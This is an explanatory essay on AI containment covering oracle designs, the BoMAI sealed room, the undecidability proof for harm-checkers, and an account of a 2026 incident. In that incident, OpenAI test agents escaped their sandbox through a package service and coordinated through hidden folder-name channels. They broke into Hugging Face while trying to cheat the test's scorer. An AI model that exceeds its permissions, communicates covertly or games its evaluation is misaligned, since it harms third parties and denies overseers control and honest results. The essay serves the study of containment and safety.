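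Later designs try to make an oracle safe either by keeping its answers too small to do harm or by designing its rewards so that it gains nothing from influencing the outside world.

### How much an answer can carry

A system that has to pick one of N listed answers sends at most

log₂ N bits.

A choice among 1,024 answers carries 10 bits. A page of 500 words has about 3,000 characters, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated in 1951 that English prose carries roughly one bit per letter. A page therefore carries about 3,000 bits, 300 times as much, which allows about 2³⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, a number with more than 900 digits. A person can read all 1,024 answers before the system starts and cross out any that look dangerous, but can't do the same for every page the system might write.

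Armstrong and O'Rourke based the "low-bandwidth oracle" in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) on this idea. They assumed that the system is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one possible message would get it released, and that it values release above everything else. Such a system would send that message if it could write anything, but if it can only choose from a list, it can't send the message unless somebody has put it there. A more capable system would choose better from the list but could not add to it, so this protection doesn't weaken as AI improves, provided that the operators screened the list correctly and the software enforces it.

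The cost is in usefulness. The table shows what the company with the faulty billing program would get from outputs of different sizes.

| Permitted output | Bits | What the company learns | What its developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | Whether the fault is in the tax calculation | Find the fault and fix it |
| One of 32 files | 5 | Which file has the fault | Search the file and write a fix |
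| One of 1,024 functions | 10 | Which function has the fault | Write a fix |
| A page of text | About 3,000 | An explanation and a proposed fix | Check the fix |

Finding the faulty function in a program suits a narrow oracle that picks from a list of possible answers, because the answer is hard to find but easy to check. The list is much less useful for getting a new design, since a person has to think of the design before it can go on the list. Many of the things people hope to get from very capable AI are ideas that nobody has had yet.

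A list can still be useful for questions without an obvious right answer. Suppose a funder asks which of many research projects is most likely to succeed. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the oracle's choice along with another picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out than the random one. The funder can judge "better" entirely subjectively, but has to pay for a random project each time and wait for both to finish.

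### When safe answers add up

Three hundred answers of ten bits each carry as much information as a page of text. A system that answers 30 questions a day could spell out a page in ten days, using only answers that look harmless individually.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's defence is to make the reward *episodic*, meaning that the system maximises only the reward for its next answer. It then has no reason to start a message that would bring a reward many questions later. The operators also have to settle each reward before they ask the next question. To show why, Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine operators who trust messages of up to 5 bits but need to choose among 1,024 answers. The operators ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5.

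If the operators can check the first half of the answer alone, they can reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. If they can check only the complete answer, neither oracle has been rewarded when somebody reads the combined message. Each may then do best by supplying half of a message that gets them both released. The operators have screened 32 possible halves for each oracle, but not the 1,024 combinations.

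Narrow oracles are therefore best for problems that break down into small steps whose answers can be checked separately. Those are also the problems people can most easily solve without an oracle.

### Predicting a world in which nobody reads the answer

A short answer can also change what it predicts. If an oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and make the prediction true. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle rewarded when its answers come true may well phrase them to be self-fulfilling. People who ask about future risks usually want the opposite, a warning that turns out false because somebody acted on it.

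Armstrong and O'Rourke's *counterfactual oracle* gets round this by paying the system only when nobody sees its answer. With some small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits to see what really happens and scores the prediction. The rest of the time, the oracle gets nothing and shuts down, and only then do people read what it wrote. Its reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

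where I is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the highest expected score for reporting the average value the oracle expects. One such rule is S = −(F − o)². Since the oracle earns nothing when people read its answer, it can't increase its reward by manipulating them. The answers can therefore be long, which is a big advantage over choosing from a list.

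In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. Hidden predictions had no effect, but a published prediction changed the company's profit to 70% of what it would have been, plus 60% of the prediction. So if a company would have made 6, a published prediction of 6 raised its profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on published ones.

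An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would have a reason to predict 10.5 for the same company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle's prediction of 6 is wrong about what happens after publication, but it shows what would have happened without the oracle.

The method has several practical limits. The oracle learns only from erasures, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, the operators have to ask a hundred questions for each one it learns from. They also need questions whose answers an automatic system can score later. For example, an oracle asked whether a medical treatment works will give a useful answer only if somebody would test the treatment even after an erasure. After an erasure, the operators also can't put the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict a world in which people had read the second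 one's answer. The scoring system also has to be safe from manipulation.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the imagined world the system uses for planning, so users would not lose any real answers.

### The sealed room

In reinforcement learning, a system learns to choose actions that earn high reward. A capable enough system might earn the most by taking control of whatever supplies the reward and disabling anyone who could interfere. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) raises this concern and proposes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a design meant to remove that motive without limiting the system to a short list of answers.

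The computer sits in a sealed room with a human operator. The system prints text on a screen, up to a fixed length, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. An episode consists of a fixed number of these exchanges, and the system tries to maximise only its total reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and every remaining exchange earns zero. The system's text can affect the outside world only after its rewards for that episode are settled, so taking over the world would earn it no additional reward.

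The room has to confine the operator as well as the computer, since the operator could carry a message out. Cohen and colleagues sketch a glass box inside two concrete ones, with near-vacuums between them and a Faraday cage around the outside. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If the pressure rises in either vacuum, the computer's memory is erased and the whole structure explodes. They consider this less of an occupational hazard than coal mining, and they think a nation or a large company could afford the structure. The hardest part to design is the solid support holding up the glass box, because vibrations can travel through it.

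A sealed room works only if the system also believes that outside events can't affect its reward. Cohen and colleagues describe a system that considers whether it could trick the operator into having somebody alter the computer's memory later to show a higher reward. As long as nobody has altered the memory, "my reward is what the operator gives" and "my reward is what the computer has stored" fit the system's experience equally well.

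Their solution is to favour world-models that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells gets a starting weight proportional to

β^ℓ, with β between 0 and 1.

If β is one half, ten extra cells divide a model's weight by 1,024. A model that includes changes in the outside world during an episode should need more cells than one in which that world stays frozen until the door opens, so the system should come to prefer the frozen version. The theorem concerns "benign" models, in which the system's actions cannot affect its reward by way of the outside world. As β approaches zero, the probability that the system always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards approaches 1. By a separate theorem, the system eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes. It needs the mentor's help less and less.

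These results depend on several conditions:

- *The room is sealed.* No information leaves during an episode.
- *The truth is among the options.* The system's set of possible world-models has to include the correct one, and its set of possible mentors the real mentor. According to the journal version, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, this means simulating the entire world alongside many other models, so nobody could run the algorithm as written.
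- *Dangerous models need more memory.* Any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign has to use more memory than the true one.
- *Nobody has tampered with the computer.*

The memory condition is the least certain. As preliminary evidence, Cohen and colleagues looked at ten simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and found that successful neural networks tended to be larger for tasks with more variables. But the networks for two versions of a walking task had widths of 400 and 1,600, even though both versions had the same number of variables. Ten small tasks are also very weak evidence about models of the whole world.

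The guarantee also holds only in the long run. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the system would first learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and only much later learn enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible, especially if the mentor shows it early on what opening the door does, but a system that starts with extensive knowledge of the world, as a language model does, would not learn these things in that order.

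The theorem is probably most useful for showing that great intelligence doesn't by itself give a system a reason to seek power outside its box. It is hard to apply to current AI because it assumes designers can specify exactly what a system maximises. Developers can limit training rewards to single episodes, but the trained model may still develop longer-term aims. The low-bandwidth and counterfactual oracles also rely on episodic rewards, although a screened list gives some protection even if the system has other aims.

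### Objections to small answers

A ten-bit answer can settle a very large decision. A government that asks an oracle whether to go to war gets a single bit, and no output limit makes that bit safe. Defenders can reply that people choose the questions and can leave out any option they would not accept. Armstrong and O'Rourke also advise against questions where naming a possibility could turn it from unlikely to likely, and prefer those where the best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. Restricting questions in these ways works well for choosing which function to inspect, but it offers little protection when every option is drastic, because the damage can be as great as the most harmful option on the list.

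People may also act on answers they can't check. Cohen and colleagues accept that their system has an incentive to give convincing solutions, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. They argue that this deception isn't catastrophic because the system has no ambitions outside the room, so developers can keep adjusting it until it works. After a faulty answer, for example, the operators could spend the next episode asking for the best argument against a new proposal, and so get better at judging later ones. This seems reasonable when mistakes show up quickly and people can undo them, but less so for a medical treatment whose harm takes ten years to appear.

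The system might also threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gives it a high reward. Cohen and colleagues argue that it can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. But an operator who does nothing also can't use the system's answer, and one who has been deceived may not know which actions to avoid.

Other AI systems could do some of the checking. Bostrom suggested building several slightly different oracles and showing people an answer only if all of them agree. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (Negozio, 2025) proposes removing the human reader. Several very different superintelligences are kept in separate boxes and evaluate each other's proofs that they are aligned, meaning their aims fit human interests. They gain or lose reputation depending on whether their judgements match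 those of the largest group that consistently agrees. A system can leave its box once it has a high reputation and several other high-reputation systems have verified its proof.

Negozio compares this to a professor who separates students claiming to have missed an exam because of a flat tyre and asks each one which tyre it was. Liars who can't communicate will probably give different answers. But the systems can read each other's proofs, so they can communicate. Negozio would terminate any system caught hiding messages there, offer large rewards for reporting them, and treat an undetected message as one that nobody received. That last step doesn't follow, because the intended recipient could understand a message and choose not to report it. The protocol also assumes that people can build sufficiently different superintelligences. It proposes a way to decide when to open a box, but doesn't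 specify the physical containment.

### Competition from agents

Oracles also have to compete with systems that do the whole job. A company that can buy a finished fix has little reason to pay for an oracle that only names the faulty function. An oracle that writes text is also easy to turn into an agent. A short program can ask it which command to run next, run the command, send back the result and ask again. The coding agents deployed in 2026 work much like this. Even a developer who trained a model entirely offline would face the same commercial pressure when deploying it.

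These agents lack nearly all the protections in the oracle designs. They write code freely instead of choosing from a screened list, and they can produce far more than a page of output for a single task. Computers often run their commands before anyone reads them. When an agent browses the web or calls an outside service, the result comes back while it is still working, so changing something outside can help it finish the task. The sealed room is meant to remove that connection. A chatbot without tools is closer to an oracle, but it still writes pages of text for people who may act on them immediately.

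Defenders of oracles can reply that an oracle doesn't need to win the whole market. A developer could restrict its newest and least understood model to narrow questions with checkable answers, while selling agents built on models it understands better. The developer would lose some revenue, and a rival might release a comparable model as an agent first. Oracles therefore seem more realistic as a temporary stage for each new model than as a permanent alternative to agents, unless competitors agree to the same limits or a government imposes them.

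Developers can also use part of the sealed-room design for agents. The billing company could give its agent a copy of the program and all the packages it needs on a computer with no network connection, end the session before anybody opens the result, and take out only the finished fix. The agent could not look up documentation or download a package that someone forgot to include, so it would fail at some tasks that a connected agent could finish.

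## The proof that containment is undecidable

Restricting an oracle's answers makes it less useful, so keepers might prefer to inspect what a system is about to do and block only the harmful part. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) considers an ideal checker that takes any program and its input and always decides correctly whether running it would harm people. The paper proves that nobody can write such a checker. The proof takes a few lines and relies on a result from the 1930s about whether programs stop.

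### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten to zero will finish, while one that keeps adding 1 to a number forever won't. For other programs, it is much harder to tell. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. If the conjecture is true, the program runs forever, but mathematicians have been trying to prove it since 1742 without success.

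Watching the program can show that it stops, but not that it runs forever, because a program still running after a year may stop the next day.

The halting problem is to write a single program that takes any program T and any input I, and always answers correctly, in a finite time, whether T would stop when run on I. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible. Suppose somebody had written such a program, called Halt(T, I). A programmer could then use it to build another program, Contrary, which takes the code of a program T and works as follows:

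1. Contrary runs Halt(T, T) to find out whether T would stop if it received its own code as input.
2. If the answer is yes, Contrary goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.

Suppose the programmer runs Contrary on its own code. If Halt predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary loops forever. If Halt predicts that Contrary will loop forever, Contrary stops. Halt is wrong either way, so a Halt that is always right cannot exist.

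Computer scientists call a yes-or-no problem *undecidable* if no program can finish and answer correctly in every case. Individual cases may still be easy, as the countdown is.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on an input D, the state of the world, and acts on the world according to the output. They call it containable if some control strategy prevents it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, "and allows it otherwise". Without that last condition, a keeper could contain the machine by never switching it on.

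The strategy needs a function Harm(R, D), which answers whether running R on D would harm humans. A second function, Control(R, D), blocks the run if the answer is yes and allows it if the answer is no. They generously assume that somebody has already defined harm precisely. The proof then shows that Harm cannot exist:

1. Take any program T and any input I. Running T on I harms nobody, because it is a pure calculation with no connection to the outside world.
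2. Build a program called HaltHarm(T, I), which runs T on I and then, if that ever finishes, carries out a harmful instruction.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful instruction only if T stops. It therefore harms people if T stops on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
4. Apply the harm-checker to HaltHarm with the input (T, I). A correct answer about harm is also a correct answer about whether T stops.
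5. Since T and I could be anything, the harm-checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

If T is the Goldbach program, for example, the checker would have to settle Goldbach's conjecture. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) uses the same example, except that its program opens a safe instead of harming anyone.

These steps don't depend on intelligence, and they also apply to a spreadsheet that can run macros. The proof covers superintelligence by separately assuming that such a machine must be able to simulate any other program and that its language includes a harmful instruction.

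Every checker gives a wrong answer, or never answers, for at least one program and input. A wrong answer could mean allowing something harmful or refusing something harmless, and the theorem does not establish which.

Iyad Rahwan, who co-wrote the paper, worried that the checker might never return a result. In the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, he said that nobody would know whether the checker was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, which would make the checker unusable. A time limit mostly solves this problem, provided that the AI stays switched off until the checker finds it safe.

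### A checker that is safe but over-cautious

Suppose the billing company checks each program by simulating it on its actual input for up to 1,000 steps. The checker allows a program if it finishes within that limit without reaching a harmful instruction, and refuses all others.

| Program | Harmful? | Decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up 100 invoices in 400 steps and stops | No | Allow | Yes |
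| Does harm at step 50 | Yes | Refuse | Yes |
| Waits a million steps, then does harm | Yes | Refuse | Yes |
| Adds up 1,000 invoices in 4,000 steps and stops | No | Refuse | No |
| Looks for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture and does harm if it finds one | Nobody knows | Refuse | Nobody knows |

This checker always finishes and never allows a harmful program, so its only mistakes are refusals of harmless ones. Raising the limit to 5,000 steps would let the larger batch of invoices through. However high the limit, the checker would still refuse a harmless program that is meant to run indefinitely, such as one that waits for customers' orders.

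The default makes the checker safe. If it allowed every program that had done no harm after 1,000 steps, it would allow the one that waits a million steps. Pérez-Acle tested the Goldbach program with this permissive default, in tests lasting from ten steps to a million, and the program passed every one.

A different cautious checker could read the code and allow any program that doesn't contain the harmful instruction. It would allow the order-taking program but refuse one that contains the instruction and never reaches it. The company could use both checkers and allow any program that either one approves, since neither ever approves a harmful program. It could keep adding such checkers and refuse fewer and fewer safe programs, but it would always refuse some. Pérez-Acle proves that any set of rules that never admits a forbidden program also leaves out some permitted program of about the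 same length as the rules.

The unavoidable refusals may be rare in practice. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, along with programs designed to predict the checker's verdict and do the opposite, and concluded that the difficulty is "adversarial rather than typical". A permissive checker would still be risky, because a capable AI system could write adversarial programs. A cautious checker would refuse those programs, so the bigger danger there is probably that keepers get tired of refusals and loosen the rules.

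Alfonseca and colleagues accept that people can use approximate checkers, but they conclude that even the best would have a small, positive error rate. This is true, though a checker whose only errors are unnecessary refusals would allow no harm.

Real checkers have two problems that the example leaves out. An agent that browses the web receives replies that the checker can't know in advance, so the simulation may not match the real run. Harm is also rarely a single recognisable instruction. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) suggests having a "judge" program check each output as it appears and replace any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then always satisfies the judge, but Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty is defining the judge. For the billing agent, the judge would have to recognise a harmful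 change to the billing code, which is also the hardest part of the developer's job.

### Particular programs

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, traces the core of the argument to a 1953 theorem by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice. The paper's main objection is that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

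This is right about most programs, but HaltHarm is itself a particular program, and no checker can decide correctly for all of its inputs. So even a fixed, fully known program can be unpredictable in general if it runs whatever it receives. CSER also replies that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, and that even a superhuman AI wouldn't need to run them. That was a reasonable answer in 2021, but it is less convincing for coding agents, which routinely write and run new programs. Their operators can still put a time limit on each program.

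Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the appeal to verification and objected that it works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligent machine would take the state of the whole world as input. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon verify such a machine. But its operators could instead verify the box, which can be small and simple however complicated its contents are. The seL4 kernel, which has a computer-checked proof, is an example of a verified component for such a box.

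They also used the busy beaver puzzle to show how hard prediction can be. In one version, the aim is to find which very simple machine with n internal states runs longest before stopping, starting from a blank tape. In 2021, the answer was known only for machines with up to four states. The best five-state machine known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 others seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did.

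Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, have since proved that 47,176,870 is the maximum number of steps a five-state machine can run before stopping. They determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and checked the proof by computer. So an undecidable problem can have a complete answer for a limited set of cases, even difficult ones. But this was the first new busy beaver value in over 40 years, and the machines are far simpler than any AI system. One six-state machine, found in 2010, runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before stopping.

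### Finite machines

The halting problem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A computer with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If it follows fixed rules and receives no new input, it must stop or return to an earlier state within 2ᵐ steps, and if it returns to an earlier state, it will repeat the same steps forever. A checker could in principle follow the computer until it stops or repeats a state.

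Checking every possible state is infeasible for all but tiny machines. With one million bits of memory, or 125 kilobytes, the number of possible states is about 301,000 digits long. Melo and colleagues therefore want designers to build AI systems that must reach a final state within a manageable number of steps, such as 2⁸⁰. Even that many steps would take about 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

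Limiting how long the programs themselves can run also makes the problem decidable. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right about what happens within the limit must do almost as much computation on some programs as running them for the whole period would take.

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) rejects the idea that finite memory avoids the undecidability problem. He accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed finite machine, given enough time, but argues that no algorithm can certify safety across finite machines of every size. This matters for a system that rewrites its own code, because its operators don't know what it will become. He also proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change.

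That counts against a permanent certificate, but operators could treat each new version as a new program and refuse to run it until a cautious checker approves it. They might then reject many harmless improvements, which would put them at a disadvantage if a competitor accepted them. Gumbau Mezquita himself lists boxing among the practical strategies that are still available, though with some sacrifice.

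### Whether the title claims too much

The theorem is about whether a program could always decide correctly if a superintelligence is safe to let out, not whether a physical barrier such as an air gap will hold. The argument relies on isolation. Alfonseca and colleagues introduce the problem by supposing that people have already confined a superintelligence perfectly and want to test whether they can safely release it. They say that the harm-checker has to simulate the dangerous program "without any effect on the external world", and that running T is harmless because it is cut off.

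The researchers' own accounts of the proof's scope vary. The paper's abstract calls total containment impossible "in principle", and the Max Planck Society announced that it would be "fundamentally impossible" to control a superintelligent AI. The announcement describes cutting the AI off from the outside world as making it less useful, but gives no proof that this would fail. When Alfonseca and colleagues posted a first version in 2016, Alfonseca told Motherboard, a technology news site, that it would not be feasible to make sure such an AI never harmed people. He was more careful in Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021), where he said that people could control a superintelligence "in some cases, but not all".

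Alfonseca and colleagues are also fairly modest in their discussion. They note that people run billions of programs on connected machines without proof that the programs are safe, and are confident enough for practical purposes. They doubt that this confidence would carry over to a superintelligence that keeps learning. The doubt is reasonable, but it comes from the system's abilities and unpredictability, not from the theorem, which applies equally to the programs on a phone.

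Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the paper's use of Rice's theorem. That theorem covers what a program computes from each input, but containment may also depend on how the program computes it. For example, a program could leak a secret to anyone watching its memory by writing the secret there and erasing it before giving an innocent answer. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem doesn't settle whether containment in this wider sense is decidable. The objection doesn't affect the HaltHarm proof, which reduces the halting problem to the harm problem without using Rice's theorem. Fox still suspects that containment is undecidable, partly because of the AI-box games, but those games are evidence about persuasion and have little bearing on what programs can decide.

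The title claims more than the theorem proves. "Cannot be contained" is defensible only under the paper's definition, which requires a containment strategy to allow every harmless action as well as block every harmful one. Most readers would call a system contained if it never got out, even if its keepers had refused many safe requests. The title of the published version of Melo and colleagues' paper, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, exaggerates in the other direction, because restricting attention to machines that always halt avoids the undecidable cases without resolving them.

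The theorem is still a good objection to the plan of boxing every new AI system until an automatic test certifies it as safe, if the test is expected to release every safe system and no dangerous one. Anyone who insists on never releasing a dangerous system will have to keep some safe ones boxed.

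## The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

Developers have to test an AI model to judge whether it is safe to release, so the sandbox has to contain the model while they are still learning what it can do. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test got out of their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to leave the sandbox or to attack another company.

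Most of the evidence comes from two reports dated August 26. OpenAI's technical report traces the causes and the company's response. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages to each other and their reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

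OpenAI was investigating itself, and Wijk and colleagues depended on it for their data. They spent six days on its premises and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and their remit didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or response. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse most of it. They couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

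### What the agents could reach

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a particular flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data called the "flag". OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it turned off the classifiers that stop its public products from helping with dangerous hacking.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

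Each agent worked in a container inside a virtual machine and had no direct internet access. It could install software packages through Artifactory, a commercial program from JFrog that OpenAI ran on its internal network. The setup was much like that of the coding agent in the first section, whose allowlist contained only a package registry.

### From the first probing to the disclosures

The table follows OpenAI's record of events. All dates are in 2026.

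| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | An agent writes a file to the package service, the first known case |
| May 8 | An agent tries to reach the internet through the service and fails |
| May 12–13 | Agents start leaving notes for each other on the service |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service |
| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the service |
| June 27 | Responders investigate an alert and let the test continue |
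| July 4–6 | The agents' traffic crashes the service, and OpenAI finds the takeover and rebuilds it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds working Hugging Face login tokens on the internet |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI investigates another alert and connects its agents to the breach |
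| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

After the tests resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 joined the main message board, more than 50 of them within a few hours of the first message. By July 13 they had sent over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Only a small share of the agents behaved this way, but with so many running, even very rare behaviour was likely to appear somewhere. If each of 20,000 agents independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a message board, there would be an 86% chance that at least one would do so, and the others would then only have to find it.

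In under 13 hours, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems. They ran code on 41 of its data-processing workers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials for its cloud accounts, internal network and messaging service. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions over five days, 7,677 of them on July 11.

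Early on July 12, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, and OpenAI had not yet noticed it.

When Hugging Face announced the breach, it did not know whose agents were responsible. According to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), the company described the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the breach had affected its own data.

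### When the boundary failed and how far the agents got

Accounts give different dates for the escape, mostly because they refer to different events. Agents first got out on May 26 by using a flaw in the package service to reach the internet. OpenAI's summary starts on July 8, when agents got out through the rebuilt service and began the activity that led to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's reconstruction, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, starts on July 9. By then the agents were working from a computer they had taken over elsewhere. They got into Hugging Face two days later.

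Agents in an unrelated experiment also wrote to Hugging Face on May 26. OpenAI had given them web access through a separate, controlled gateway, and they used leaked login tokens to set up a relay on the platform. They misused a connection they were allowed to have, so this was a different failure from the one in the package service. OpenAI has no evidence that this incident contributed to the July breach.

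The number of outside services the agents reached depends on what counts as reaching one. OpenAI says the agents exploited Hugging Face and one other service. The other was apparently a security test that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents took over the customer's container, but Modal says they did not compromise its platform.

They also used a leaked credential to enter a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls "Organization 1", where they stored stolen credentials and attack files. They passed requests through several public websites, including one that takes screenshots of web pages. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI had earlier reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, but OpenAI's final report describes only some of the outside access in detail. The primary reports therefore support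 two break-ins, at least one more account entered with a leaked credential, and some use of public tools.

### How the package service let them out

The package service downloaded software from the internet for the agents, which had no internet connection of their own. It was only supposed to fetch packages, but flaws in it let the agents make it contact other places too. Some of these flaws were *zero-days*, meaning that nobody who could fix them knew about them. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, points out that the release notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight flaws credited to OpenAI.

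The block on the agents' own connections did work. On July 9, an agent broke out of its container, took control of the virtual machine around it and tried to connect to the internet from there, but OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection. The agent then reached the internet through the package service, as other agents had been doing since the day before. That route did not require breaking out of the container.

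The agents could communicate with each other without exploiting a flaw. OpenAI had given them shared credentials for the package service, so an agent could leave a file there for others to read. After OpenAI removed the shared credentials in July, agents put their messages in folder names instead, which Lampson would have called a storage channel. This required only the permissions they needed to install packages.

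They also had little trouble understanding each other. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents make sense of very terse messages straight away, possibly because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. This is much stronger evidence than the earlier coordination games that copies of a model can use a hidden channel without agreeing on a code first. (The same report mentions that agents from other companies have improvised message boards too.)

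### Why the warnings did not stop it

Around May 26, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. OpenAI doesn't explain what the team did about it. Six weeks later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

The most likely reason is that nobody had a clear duty to pass the information on. OpenAI says unexpected behaviour by agents may not fit its usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is now writing rules for when staff must escalate such behaviour and who can stop a test. A researcher who sees an agent cheating may well consider it a problem with the training task, while a security team would see an unknown program on a network it shouldn't be able to reach.

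The delay affected the model as well as the sandbox. OpenAI trained the research model while the message board and the route to the internet were available. In a later review of one of the training runs behind the model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly probed their surroundings as training went on and sometimes earned rewards for it. Agents also spread more serious information to each other much more often. If OpenAI had closed the route in May, the model might have been less inclined to look for one in July.

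On June 27, a monitoring tool detected something scanning OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scanning to the hacking test and found that agents were using the package service both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI doesn't give their reasons, but hacking-like activity is easy to dismiss as normal during a hacking test.

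The July 5 alert got a stronger response because the package service had stopped working. Responders found that agents had full control of it. They took it offline, blocked the flaw, reported it to JFrog and brought up a new copy. Two days later the tests were running again. The new copy had come online early on July 6, and agents got through it again within 47 hours. In 1972 the Anderson panel had criticised this cycle of finding and fixing flaws, and it failed here as the panel had warned.

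OpenAI did not detect the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The alert on July 19 concerned a separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, where agents took control of a cluster of servers over the next few hours. While investigating, responders found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its breach. That was 55 days after agents first reached the internet through the package service.

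Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on others. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reaches a similar view. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI designed that system knowing what had happened. An alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the test, and the staff who investigated on June 27 did not stop it.

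### What the agents were trying to do

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on the test. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's view that the agents had guessed Hugging Face might host the test's models, datasets and reference solutions. OpenAI likewise describes agents looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents wanted to cheat but think their main aim was to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

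Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But the paper that introduced ExploitGym had led them to believe that the scorer would also check the record of their actions for use of the intended flaw. They hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how to fool this check.

The agents broke into another company to get around a check that OpenAI had not set up. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it had calculated.

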